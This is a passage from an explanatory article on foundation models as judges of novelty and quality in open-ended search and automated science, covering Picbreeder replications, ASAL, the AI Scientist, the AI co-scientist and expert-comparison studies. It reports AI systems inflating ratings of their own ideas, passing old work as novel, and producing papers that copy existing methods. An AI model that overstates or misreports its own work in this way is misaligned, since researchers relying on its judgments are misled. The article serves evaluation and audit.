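The researchers varied how often a random choice replaced the model's, how many earlier turns the model could see, and how many personalities they gave it through the prompt. The default was no random choices, one earlier turn and no personalities.

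| Setting | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| 5% random choices | 0.086 | 0.619 | 0.702 | 0.246 |
| 25% random choices | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| 50% random choices | 0.085 | 0.633 | 0.709 | 0.260 |
| 75% random choices | 0.084 | 0.639 | 0.706 | 0.303 |
| 100% random choices | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.275 |
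| No earlier turns | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| 2 earlier turns | 0.083 | 0.583 | 0.675 | 0.339 |
| 10 earlier turns | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| All 20 turns | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| No model at all | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
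| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

The standard errors are at most 0.003 for recall, 0.021 for visual coverage, 0.013 for semantic coverage and 0.040 for tree balance. In the row "100% random choices", the model still chose where each session started and rated the archive. In the row "No model at all", everything was random.

Earle and colleagues find the human archive plainly more diverse and evocative than anything the models produced. Their measurements are less clear, with people leading outright only on visual coverage. On recall, people score just 0.009 above chance, and the default run scores 0.007 above it. On visual coverage, the default run is no better than chance, which suggests that the model's choices made the pictures more recognisable without making them more varied. The researchers designed the measures to capture what they felt was special about the human archive,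 and no independent viewers rated either archive, so the measurements can't establish whether that impression is right.

### Copies and favourites

Without random choices, the archives were very likely to contain dozens of trivial variations on one form. Foxes and fishbones kept recurring in one archive. This is mode collapse, in which a search settles into many near-copies of a few forms. It is the same problem as the ball-kicking one, except that here a foundation model did the judging. In early trials, the model could choose when to publish, and it often published one small variation after another, even when the prompt warned against it. The researchers therefore fixed the length of the sessions.

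Replacing a quarter of the choices with random ones raised both kinds of coverage and kept recall steady. With more randomness, the pictures became less sharp and recall fell.

The favourites persisted however much noise the researchers added. Even when every choice within a session was random, the family tree stayed less balanced than the human one, because the model kept returning to the same pictures as starting points. The pictures looked more diverse but were still closely related. Earle and colleagues call this "stubborn favoritism" and suggest it could be a barrier to using such models to drive open-ended search. A few recognisable forms emerged in these runs, and recall was slightly above pure chance, so the model's choice of starting points steered the search a little.

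With no earlier turns in its prompt, the model produced many duplicates. Including one turn worked much better, but including two lowered recall and both kinds of coverage, and with ten, recall was no better than chance. The researchers had expected more history to help the model avoid repeating itself. Instead, in several of the six ten-turn runs, the archives were full of nearly photorealistic soda cans seen from above, while other settings produced almost none. The researchers suspect that the model's earlier choices reinforced one another in a loop. Long prompts may also have overloaded it.

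With all 20 turns in memory, coverage recovered, but recall didn't return to the default level. Only in this setting, the prompt also included instructions to name the most similar picture in the archive, explain how the new one differed, and not publish anything redundant or boring. The recovery may have come from those instructions rather than from the longer memory.

This was also the only setting in which the model still had access to the archive sample when it published. By default, it had access only when it chose a starting point and during the first selection. Some of the copies may therefore reflect missing information rather than poor judgment.

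Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, had lower recall than Gemini 2.5 Pro and often kept choosing mushroom-like shapes. Smaller Gemini models drifted towards fine-grained noise, and two Qwen models ended up choosing nothing else. Models that are better at other tasks don't seem to select better here, though this comparison covers only one task and one set of instructions.

The family trees also show what kind of stepping stones the models were missing. Earle and colleagues traced two similar pictures of a car back through their published ancestors. The human line went from a face to an eye to a frog to the car. The model's line went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and the car. This is only one pair, but the researchers believe it is typical and that people take bigger leaps between publications than the models do.

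A picture's value as a stepping stone also depends on the network that draws it, which neither people nor models can see. If small changes to the network produce other sensible pictures, the search can build on the picture. The researchers took a skull that one of the models had evolved and varied its network's connections one at a time. Most of the altered pictures still looked like skulls. Earlier work on a skull that people had evolved had found single connections that opened the mouth or made an eye wink, but no connection in the model's skull had such a distinct effect. The model's skull was also cruder, so the difference may not be due to whether people or a model did the selecting.

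### A thousand personalities and a lot of static

On the original site, thousands of people with different tastes worked on the same archive. To imitate this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,000 short personality traits, such as "You are searching for the specific yellow of a lemon rind." For each session, they drew a trait at random from a pool of 10, 100 or 1,000 and put it at the start of the prompt.

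Ten personalities were too few to help with variety. They seem to have divided the archive among themselves, because each could always find some of its own earlier work in the sample of 100. One was looking for the dry red of terracotta clay and filled its part of the archive with nearly identical swatches of that colour. With 100 personalities, recall matched that of the human archive. With 1,000, semantic coverage was the highest in the study and slightly above the human figure, though that difference is well within the margin of error.

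But when the researchers looked at those archives, they found that 10–20% of the pictures were uninterpretable patterns, mostly grey and finely detailed. Other settings produced almost none.

Semantic coverage compares Gemini's captions rather than the pictures themselves, which can explain the high score. A person might describe 300 such patterns as patches of static, and those captions would be close together. If Gemini instead describes one as rippling water and another as woven cloth (these captions are invented), their text embeddings will be far apart and the archive will appear to contain many different things. A small share of the pictures can have this effect, because 101 widely separated captions are enough to determine the radius and the patterns made up 200 to 400 of the 2,000 pictures.

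The archives made entirely by chance had one of the lower semantic coverages in the study, at 0.692, so noise alone does not produce such a score. In the 1,000-personality archives, Gemini selected patterns over many rounds, each time under some trait, and then wrote the captions. Earle and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may read its trait into a meaningless picture. They also suggest that some patterns became hubs that many personalities adjusted in turn, until one picture suited several of them. At least one trait gave the model a taste for bad analogue television reception, which is almost a direct request for noise.

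This remains a hypothesis. Visual coverage, which doesn't use captions, was also the highest of any model-driven setting, so some of the added variety may be real. The researchers propose captioning each picture several times. If the descriptions of a pattern keep changing, the variety comes from the captioning rather than the picture. Another check would be to recompute the score without the patterns.

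### Scoring simulated life with embeddings

In the Picbreeder experiment, a run long enough to match the human archive, with full memory, costs about $10,000. A cheaper method uses only a model's embeddings and never asks the model a question. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, ASAL, which searches for interesting simulations in artificial life, a field that uses simulation to study life as it is and as it could be.

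The best-known such simulation is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either living or dead. A cell's next state depends on whether it is alive now and how many of its eight neighbours are alive. This gives 2 × 9 = 18 possible situations. A rule of this type determines whether the cell will be living or dead after each one, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 such rules, including the Game of Life.

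ASAL uses CLIP, a model that computes comparable embeddings for images and text. It can search for a simulation that matches a description, for a set of simulations that differ from one another, or for a simulation that keeps producing something new. For the last of these it takes frames from one simulation and compares each with all the earlier ones. If s(T, T′) is the similarity between the frames at times T and T′, then

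open-endedness score = average over T of [1 − max s(T, T′) over all T′ < T].

This is the novelty-search formula with a single nearest neighbour, and the simulation's own past serves as the archive.

Kumar and colleagues scored all 262,144 rules, running each from 256 random starts for 2,048 steps and comparing 32 frames. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5%. That is reassuring but not a demanding test, because the top 5% contains about 13,000 rules and this is the one famous example they report. They also plotted how far three simulations travel through CLIP's own space over time. The one CLIP had selected travelled farther than the Game of Life and much farther than one selected by comparing pixels, but it was bound to do well because CLIP also supplied the measure of distance.

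The score rewards novelty but has no term for learnability, the other half of Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. Steady static would probably score low, since CLIP is likely to treat one screen of static much like another, which is an improvement on comparing pixels. But a slide show of unrelated photographs would score very well. The researchers suspected that their most flexible type of simulation would produce novelty without meaningful structure, so they left it out of this search.

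To test how much the choice of model matters, the ASAL researchers repeated the search for diverse sets, replacing CLIP first with DINOv2, a model trained only on images, and then with raw pixels. They judged CLIP slightly better than DINOv2 at producing the kind of diversity that people notice, and both much better than pixels. They judged the results by eye and report no ratings from anyone else. Their claim that ASAL's measurements are "human-aligned" rests mainly on earlier findings that models trained on large amounts of natural data often represent images much as people do. Those findings may not apply to images of simulated life.

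ASAL's numbers can also seem to describe the simulation more directly than they do. In one experiment with coloured particles that attract and repel each other, Kumar and colleagues report that a caterpillar appears only with at least 1,000 particles. They measured the similarity between CLIP's embedding of the picture and its embedding of the words "a caterpillar", which the search was designed to increase, just as Nguyen and colleagues' search was designed to increase a classifier's confidence. The paper prints the pictures, so readers can judge the likeness for themselves, but an unattended search would rely on the similarity score alone.

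*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) added a second model that sets ASAL's targets. A person supplies the first description, such as "a caterpillar" or "a pepperoni pizza", and ASAL finds a simulation that matches it. Gemma 3, a small vision-language model, then receives a video of the simulation and writes the next target, with instructions to be bold and to move away from what came before. The researchers ran eight rounds from each of nine starting descriptions in Lenia, a version of the Game of Life with continuous space and time.

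In one version, the search optimised for only the newest target, and Gemma was given only the target before it. The last simulation's open-endedness score was on average 0.009 ± 0.004 higher than the first's, and the score rose in seven of the nine runs. In the other version, the search optimised for the whole list of targets so far, and Gemma was given that list. The average gain was 0.002 ± 0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even the larger gain is hard to interpret, because CLIP both guided the search and supplied the score, and the last simulation had received eight times as much optimisation as the first.

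As with Picbreeder, showing the model more history led to repetition. In the run that began with "a flower", Gemma used the word "fragment" in each of the last four targets. Baid and colleagues think that seeing its earlier prompts made Gemma write similar ones. The simulations also became more alike because each new target was a smaller part of a growing list. The version with less history was more varied, but its stages had little to do with each other, so the search produced novelty without building on what it had already found. In one run, a purple creature glided across the first simulation, but nothing in the later ones resembled it.

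### How much of this is due to distance?

CPPN pictures are far from photographs in their medium, but that distance does not explain every failure. AlexNet did reasonably well on the pictures that people had bred on Picbreeder, and its first choice of label was often related to the name the breeder had given. Those pictures came from the same kind of network as the fooling pictures and were just as foreign to a classifier trained on photographs. However, people had chosen the Picbreeder pictures, while a search had chosen the fooling pictures for how confidently the classifier labelled them. Distance leaves room for large errors, and a search that optimises against the judge finds them.

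The Picbreeder replication shows the same contrast, between noise that arose by chance and noise that Gemini had repeatedly selected. The evidence is weaker there because nobody has checked what people would say about those patterns.

The replication's prompt also favoured familiar images. Earle and colleagues describe their agents as having no explicit objective, but the prompt told the model to "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects". It asked for greyscale about 78% of the time and for colour in 64% of the published pictures. Some of the model's caution may therefore come from following the prompt. Semantic recall favours the familiar too, since a striking new form that matches none of the 1,824 names adds nothing to the score. High recall shows that a model can find known things in an unfamiliar medium, but not that it can recognise a worthwhile new thing.

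Another possible cause is that the model misread the images. The pictures were only 128 pixels wide, and the model had to compare 15 of them at a time, or 100 when choosing where to start. In its written reasons, it sometimes mixed up their positions or misdescribed what was in them. Some poor choices may therefore reflect these errors rather than poor judgment of what is interesting.

Unlike the models, the people on the original site could also browse the whole archive, read titles and tags, and stop whenever they liked. Half of their sessions lasted 11 generations or fewer, and the longest lasted 765, while every model session lasted 20.

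Earle and colleagues call for user studies in which people again judge the pictures or use the system under controlled conditions. Such a study could give people and models the same 15 pictures, instructions and view of the archive. If the models also described each picture before choosing, the researchers could tell whether a model had misread a picture or had read it correctly and still preferred another fishbone after many similar ones.

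## How do automated-science systems judge their own ideas?

A research paper may take an expert days to assess, so a program that writes hundreds of them depends heavily on model judges. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a program, which the company Sakana AI developed with university researchers. It proposes ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments, and writes and reviews a paper for about $15.

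People supply a small working experiment, such as code that trains a language model on Shakespeare. A model reads the code and the archive of earlier ideas, proposes a new idea, and rates its interestingness, novelty and feasibility from 1 to 10. The system then searches the literature for similar work. If the idea passes this check, the system runs the experiments and writes the paper, and a model reviews the paper using the form from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

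### Self-ratings and the literature search

Lu and colleagues prompt the model to be "cautious and realistic" in its ratings, but this has little effect. In one run, which they print in order, the example idea at the start scored 6 for interestingness and 4 for novelty. The next six ideas, all written by the model, scored 8 or 9 for interestingness and 7 to 9 for novelty. Scores this close together can hardly identify the best idea, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the model overestimates its own ideas. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) reports a similar problem, with model judges rating model-written research questions as highly novel while experts preferred the questions behind real papers.

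For the literature search, the model queries Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and reads the abstracts of the top ten results. It has up to ten rounds. Its instructions are to be a harsh critic and to call the idea novel if, after enough searching, it has found no paper that overlaps significantly with it.

Lu and colleagues tried four models on three topics. Counting the few examples that people had supplied, 515 of 616 ideas (84%) passed the novelty check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 95% of its ideas and Llama 3.1 passed 70%. Each model judged its own ideas, so these rates don't show that Claude's were newer.

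Failing to find a paper is weak evidence that none exists. According to the prompt, a query works best if the model can recall the paper's exact name or its authors. The check is therefore strongest on papers the model already knows and weakest on obscure work and work that describes the same idea in different words, where a judge is most likely to mistake an unfamiliar idea for a new one. The verdicts may also depend on the prompt's wording. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) found that small changes to a novelty judge's prompt could reverse many of its decisions.

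### Choosing among experiments

Unlike the first version, *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) needs no starting code and searches the literature during the idea stage, so the model can revise an idea in light of what it finds. It also uses model judges more during the experiments. The first version ran its experiments one after another, each building on the last, whereas the second builds a tree in which each node holds the code and results of one experiment. A model chooses which nodes to develop further based on the performance figures, the course of the training and the plots. At the end of each of four stages, a model picks one node to carry forward. A vision-language model also inspects the plots, and the program marks an experiment as faulty if its plots are unlabelled or misleading.

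These choices resemble the selection of parents in Picbreeder. An experiment with poor but puzzling results might be a stepping stone to a later discovery, but a judge that selects for good performance is unlikely to keep it. Yamada and colleagues don't report how often their system dropped such experiments.

In the program's best-known test, people made some of the most important choices. The program generated about 40 ideas for a workshop on negative results at ICLR, another leading conference. The researchers picked three ideas, ran the program several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each. They compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready for review. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones.

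One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. The test shows that the program can write a passable workshop paper, but not that its model judges can identify one, because people chose the papers. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the program could produce at least one such paper, not how often it would.

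The paper reported that a method for helping networks combine familiar parts in new ways did not work. When the developers examined its code, they found about 57% overlap between the training and test sets, which could make the results unreliable. Neither of the two reviews they published mentions the overlap, so acceptance by human reviewers is also a limited guide to a paper's worth.

### What the automated reviewer's accuracy means

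In the 2024 version, the reviewer was GPT-4o, which read a paper's text but could not see its figures. It wrote five reviews and combined them into one. Lu and colleagues tested it on 500 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and compared its decisions with the conference's. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepted and the share of rejected papers that it also rejected. The reviewer scored 65%, compared with 66% for people and 50% for guessing.

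The human figure comes from a different set of papers. In 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review some of the same submissions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two NeurIPS experiments of this kind showed that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Because conference decisions are so noisy, even a perfect judge of quality would often disagree with them.

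Lu and colleagues also point out two flaws in the test. The papers were old enough that GPT-4o might have seen them in training. The accepted papers were available only in their final versions, while the rejected ones were in their original form, so a judge could score above chance partly by detecting which papers had been revised.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first flaw. It tests a newer reviewer, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 and on a separate set from 2025, after the model's training data ended. The reviewer's balanced accuracy was 69% on the older papers and 66% on the newer ones, and the researchers conclude that it performs about as well as people. The table also shows the errors behind these averages.

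| Reviewer | Papers | Balanced accuracy | Share of rejected papers it accepted | Share of accepted papers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| 2024 version | ICLR 2022 | 65% | 31% | 39% |
| 2026 version | ICLR 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| 2026 version | ICLR 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

Among the 2025 papers, human reviewers rejected about half of the good ones and accepted few of the bad ones. The automated reviewer had the same balanced accuracy but made the opposite errors, accepting about half of the bad papers and rejecting few of the good ones.

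The difference matters when most papers are weak. Suppose a program writes 1,000 papers, of which 100 are good. With the error rates for 2025, the reviewer would accept 83 good papers and 468 weak ones, so only 15% of the accepted papers would be good. With the human error rates, it would accept 48 good papers and 153 weak ones, so 24% would be good. A lenient judge discards fewer stepping stones but fills the archive with weak work.

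The example also assumes that the error rates stay the same on papers written by a program. All the papers in these tests were ordinary conference submissions, and the reviewer may do better or worse on generated ones. This affects one of the 2026 paper's main claims, that the AI Scientist's papers improve with newer models and with more experiments, because the evidence is the reviewer's own scores. Those scores could rise because the research is better or because newer models write in a style that the reviewer scores higher.

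In one case from 2024, the program proposed a way to help a diffusion model capture both overall structure and fine detail. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into new data, in this case points that form simple two-dimensional shapes. The program gave the idea a 9 for interestingness and an 8 for novelty. The reviewer gave the finished paper a 5, compared with an average of about 6 for accepted NeurIPS papers, and recommended rejection, so it was clearly not approving everything. Its criticisms of the simple datasets and heavy computing requirements were reasonable.

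But the developers, who have published in that field, found deeper problems. The method probably worked for a different reason from the one the paper gave, and one part of the network didn't do what the paper claimed. The reviewer touched on these problems only by asking for more detail about that part. It caught weaknesses that anyone might look for in such a paper, but largely missed those that took knowledge of the subject to find.

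In principle, the reviewer's scores go into the archive and influence later ideas. In the 2024 experiments, however, the program generated ideas without waiting for reviews so that it could run more ideas at once. Those experiments therefore can't show how reliable the reviewer would remain if a search optimized for its scores over many rounds.

### Ranking hypotheses by tournament

Google's AI co-scientist compares hypotheses in pairs instead. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes a group of Gemini models that receive a research goal, mostly in biomedicine, and then propose, criticise and refine hypotheses. A model decides which of two hypotheses is better, sometimes after a simulated debate. The results determine the hypotheses' Elo ratings, a rating system from chess.

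Suppose that two hypotheses have ratings a and b. The expected score of the first, which is its estimated chance of winning, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)),

and its rating after the comparison is

new a = a + K · (S − E),

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the adjustment. For example, let a new hypothesis with a rating of 1200 meet one with 1400, and let K be 32. The newcomer's expected score is 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and its opponent loses as many. If it loses, it drops by only about 8 points, because the formula expected it to lose.

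Ranking hypotheses by Elo rating avoids the bunched scores of the AI Scientist, since every comparison has to produce a winner. But the ratings are only relative, so one hypothesis will come out on top even if they are all trivial or all old. The formula also doesn't correct for bias in the judge. If the judge prefers confident writing, confidently written hypotheses will rise, and more comparisons will only measure that preference more precisely.

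Gottweis and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that the ratings track quality. In one test, they ran the system on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and found that answers with higher ratings were more often correct. The top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. This shows that the tournament can favour correct answers where a correct answer exists. It is weak evidence that the tournament can rank new hypotheses, whose truth nobody knows yet, and no evidence that it can judge whether they are worth testing.

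Experts also assessed the system's output for 11 research goals, giving it an average of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. They preferred it to the output of several other models. Laboratory tests supported some of its proposals, including candidate drugs for leukaemia, though specialists helped choose which ones to test. These results concern the quality of the output, but they don't establish that hypotheses the system rates highly are better than those it rates lower. Testing that would require experts or laboratories to assess hypotheses from the whole range without knowing their ratings. Gottweis and colleagues caution that the system's ratings don't rest on independent ground truth.

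### What the audits found

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), Beel and colleagues ran the first version of the program and found that its literature search often labelled established concepts as novel. One of these was micro-batching, a standard way of splitting up the data when training a network. The sample was small, with only 12 proposed experiments, five of which failed because of coding errors. But micro-batching is well known, so the search didn't miss it because the sources were obscure.

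Gupta and Pruthi looked for copying on a larger scale in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025). They asked 13 experts to search for earlier work that resembled 50 research documents written by language models. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from one, and the researchers checked such cases with the earlier papers' authors. Most of the other documents also resembled existing work to some degree. As Sternlicht and colleagues note, the study looked for plagiarism rather than novelty, and a document can be unoriginal without copying anyone. The experts could also miss sources, so the 24% figure is more likely to be too low than too high for these documents.

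The AI Scientist's developers had already acknowledged some of these weaknesses in 2024, when they advised readers not to take its papers at face value and to treat them as hints of promising ideas. They also reported that different runs, and even different models, often produced very similar ideas. The second version searches the literature earlier in the process to avoid repeating existing work, but the 2026 paper still lists "naive or underdeveloped ideas" and inaccurate citations among the common failures.

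Kirgis and colleagues tested newer agents, meaning models that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about the personas of language models and the other about detecting distribution shift in models that work with tables of data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, along with computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

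The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The paper on personas nevertheless received 3 out of 4 for originality, and the other received 2. Both reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments. One objected that the agent had tested a few signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal existed.

The agents' own reviews had identified many of the same problems. In 15 rounds of revision, the reviewing model never recommended acceptance, but it mostly gave a "weak reject", which was milder than the experts' verdicts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to one lenient outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

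This makes the reviewing model look more reliable than the AI Scientist's self-ratings. However, Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviewing model's accuracy remains unknown. Both papers were bad, so a model that rejected every paper would also have been right about them.

The study has other limits. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, had already answered the same questions themselves, and were coauthors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They think the papers are bad enough that the lack of blinding hardly matters, and they have released the reviews so that others can check. Another run on the second question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways.

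### Which errors can an audit detect?

A judge of research ideas can mistake old work for new, mistake trivial work for worthwhile work, or reject good work because it is unfamiliar. We can infer little about the other errors from evidence of one, and each needs a different test.

Beel and colleagues, and Gupta and Pruthi, could detect old work that passed as new. This error is the easiest to prove because a single earlier paper is enough.

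The study by Kirgis and colleagues could detect work that was new but not worthwhile. The clearest example is the paper on personas, which scored fairly well for originality but was rejected overall. But the agents' reviewing model had also rejected it, so the study is better evidence of poor research than of a judge mistaking poor research for good. The conference tests measure this error more directly. The reviewer accepted 52% of the rejected papers from 2025, although many of those were presumably not trivial.

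None of the three audits could measure how often a judge rejects good unfamiliar work, because they examined what the systems had produced. In the 2024 experiments, the literature search discarded 101 of the 616 ideas. Some were presumably old, but others may have been new ideas worded like an existing paper. To find out, experts would have to assess the discarded and approved ideas together, without knowing which were which. The automated reviewer's 17% error rate on accepted papers doesn't measure this either, because a conference had already recognised those papers as good.

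The agents' logs provide the closest evidence. The reviewers found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first approaches. But each agent began with its most ambitious hypothesis and gave it up within ten hours, after small, inconclusive experiments. Agents had to explore for 48 hours unless another copy of the model judged that they had done enough, and one stopped after five hours. No one went back to test the abandoned hypotheses properly, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

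## Do model judges agree with experts about new research?

When a hypothesis is abandoned, experts have no paper to assess, so researchers can instead have experts and model judges rate the same ideas before anyone has tested them. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is an early and unusually large study of this kind. Forty-nine paid researchers in natural-language processing each wrote one idea, and a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A model then rewrote all the ideas in one style. Seventy-nine researchers, some of whom had also written ideas, reviewed them without knowing whether a person or the program had written each one.

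The reviewers hardly agreed. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups at random. They used one group's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other group put those ideas on the same side. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For 1,200 ICLR submissions about language models, agreement by the same measure was 71.9%. People apparently find it much harder to agree about an idea than about a finished paper with results.

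The researchers then tested whether model judges could tell the reviewers' top quarter of ideas from the bottom quarter. The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet comparing ideas in pairs, was right 53.3% of the time. GPT-4o scored 45% using the same method, and the AI Scientist's reviewer scored 43.3%. These percentages fit a test of 60 ideas, in which the best judge got 32 right and guessing would get about 30. That is too few ideas to distinguish the best judge's accuracy from the human reviewers' or from chance. The test gives no evidence that the judges shared the reviewers' taste, but the reviewers also agreed little with each other.

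The same judge had looked much better on finished papers. When Claude was shown one accepted and one rejected ICLR submission, both rewritten as proposals, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time, which is why the researchers chose it to rank their program's ideas. A developer who ran only this test would have considered the judge validated. But the drop to 53.3% doesn't cleanly measure distribution shift, because the two tests use different measures and people's agreement with each other fell by about as much.

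When experts agree so weakly, a judge could match their average better than a single expert does and still be a poor judge. Different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out over many reviews, but a model that relies on a superficial feature makes the same mistake every time. Si and colleagues warn that using a consistent model instead of reviewers may only replace scattered errors with a systematic one.

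The experts' scores also failed to predict how the ideas would turn out. Reviewers had given the generated ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ones. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 experts each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing whether each idea came from a person or a model. On many measures, the human ideas now scored higher than the generated ones. Agreement with experts is therefore a weak guide to the worth of untested ideas, since a judge that agreed perfectly with the original reviewers would have favoured the ideas that did worse in practice.

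### When judges and experts lean in opposite directions

Sinhahajari and colleagues studied research questions, which are easier to assess than full ideas because they specify what to study but not how, so nobody has to guess whether a method will work. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, has 1,434 questions from 746 computer-science papers that appeared between January 2025 and April 2026, all among the most cited tenth of their subfield. Authors don't always state their question outright, so a language model reconstructed it from the paper's contributions and the gaps in earlier work that the paper addresses. People checked 50 of these questions against the papers and approved all of them.

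Six models then read the earlier work behind each question, and each wrote five questions of its own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well it addressed a gap. They scored the questions once individually and once side by side, with the authors' question and one model's five in the same prompt.

For 50 of the comparisons with GPT-5.5, two experts in the field also judged which question was less obvious, the authors' or the best of GPT-5.5's five. They didn't know where each question came from.

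| Rater | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The judges lean strongly towards the generated questions and the experts towards the authors'. Gemini had also written the wording of the authors' questions, so a liking for its own prose can't explain its choice. But the size of the gap depends on how the benchmark defines a win. If s₀ is the score of the authors' question and s₁ to s₅ are the scores of the model's five, the model wins when

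max(s₁, …, s₅) − s₀ > 0.

The judge ranks one question from the authors and five from the model, and the model wins if any of its five comes first. A judge that can't tell good questions from bad and ranks all six at random, without ties, would therefore pick the model five times out of six, or 83% of the time, which is almost exactly Gemini's 82%. The rule is a reasonable way to test whether a model can write at least one good question, but a win rate above 50% does not establish that the judge prefers generated questions.

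The rule also helps to explain why side-by-side scoring favoured the models more. Over the whole benchmark, when Gemini scored questions separately for non-obviousness, GPT-5.5 won 44.5% of the comparisons and tied 48.4%. When Gemini scored them side by side, GPT-5.5 won 79.3% and tied 12.4%. Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that judges tend to break ties in favour of generated questions. But if all six questions in those ties had been equally good and Gemini had chosen among them at random, the 36-point fall in the tie rate would still have raised GPT-5.5's win rate by 30 points, compared with the actual rise of almost 35.

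The experts compared only two questions at a time, so they did not give GPT-5.5 five chances. If they saw whichever of the five questions the judges scored highest, that score was probably too high, because errors in the scores help determine which question ranks first. The experts and the judges would then disagree somewhat even if the judges had no general bias. An open-ended search has the same problem because it also keeps whatever its judge rates highest.

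The two experts gave the same answer on 60% of the pairs. Both usually chose the authors' question, so they would have agreed on about 49% by chance, which gives a kappa of only about 0.2. Expert 2 favored the authors' question by 28 pairs to 19, a lead small enough to be luck. The experts agreed with the judges on between 22% and 40% of the pairs, which is roughly what chance would produce given their opposite leanings (kappa between 0.03 and 0.06). Knowing an expert's answer on a particular pair was therefore almost no help in predicting a judge's.

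The experts said the generated questions imitated the form of a research gap but were often narrow, making only a small change to one of the background papers. Embeddings did not detect this. The authors' questions were closer to the background papers than the generated ones were, so a search that measured novelty by distance from those papers would have ranked the narrow questions higher.

Asking about narrowness directly worked better. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the two judges which question was less tied to its sources, the judges chose the authors' question in 82% and 90% of the 50 pairs. The researchers report that these answers correlate strongly with the experts' views on non-obviousness, because the judges matched Expert 1's choices on 72% and 76% of the pairs. They matched Expert 2's on only 46% and 50%. A program that always chose the authors' question would have matched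 Expert 1 on 78% and Expert 2 on 56%. Asking about narrowness led the judges to favor the authors' questions overall, as the experts did, but there is little evidence that it helped them identify the pairs in which the experts chose the generated question.

The researchers also removed some restrictive instructions from the question-generation prompt, which led Gemini 3.1 Pro to write broader questions. The Gemini judge scored these lower, with originality falling from 2.39 to 1.90 and non-obviousness from 1.81 to 1.46. In a new test on 50 pairs, the experts still preferred the authors' questions, by 62% and 56%. The Gemini judge still leaned towards the generated ones, while DeepSeek was now almost evenly split, 20 pairs to 19. The disagreement therefore depends on the judge and on how the questions were written, but broader questions did not eliminate it.

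### Scoring one idea at a time

Experts agree only weakly with one another, so model judges may be failing only on close calls. Sternlicht and colleagues built a test without close calls. They had Claude Opus 4.6 search the reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions for passages that affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. A doctoral student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model about 47. The researchers then kept 154 accepted papers from the top tenth of their research areas, whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. They also kept 145 rejected papers from the bottom tenth, for which the pattern of reviewers' comments on originality was reversed.

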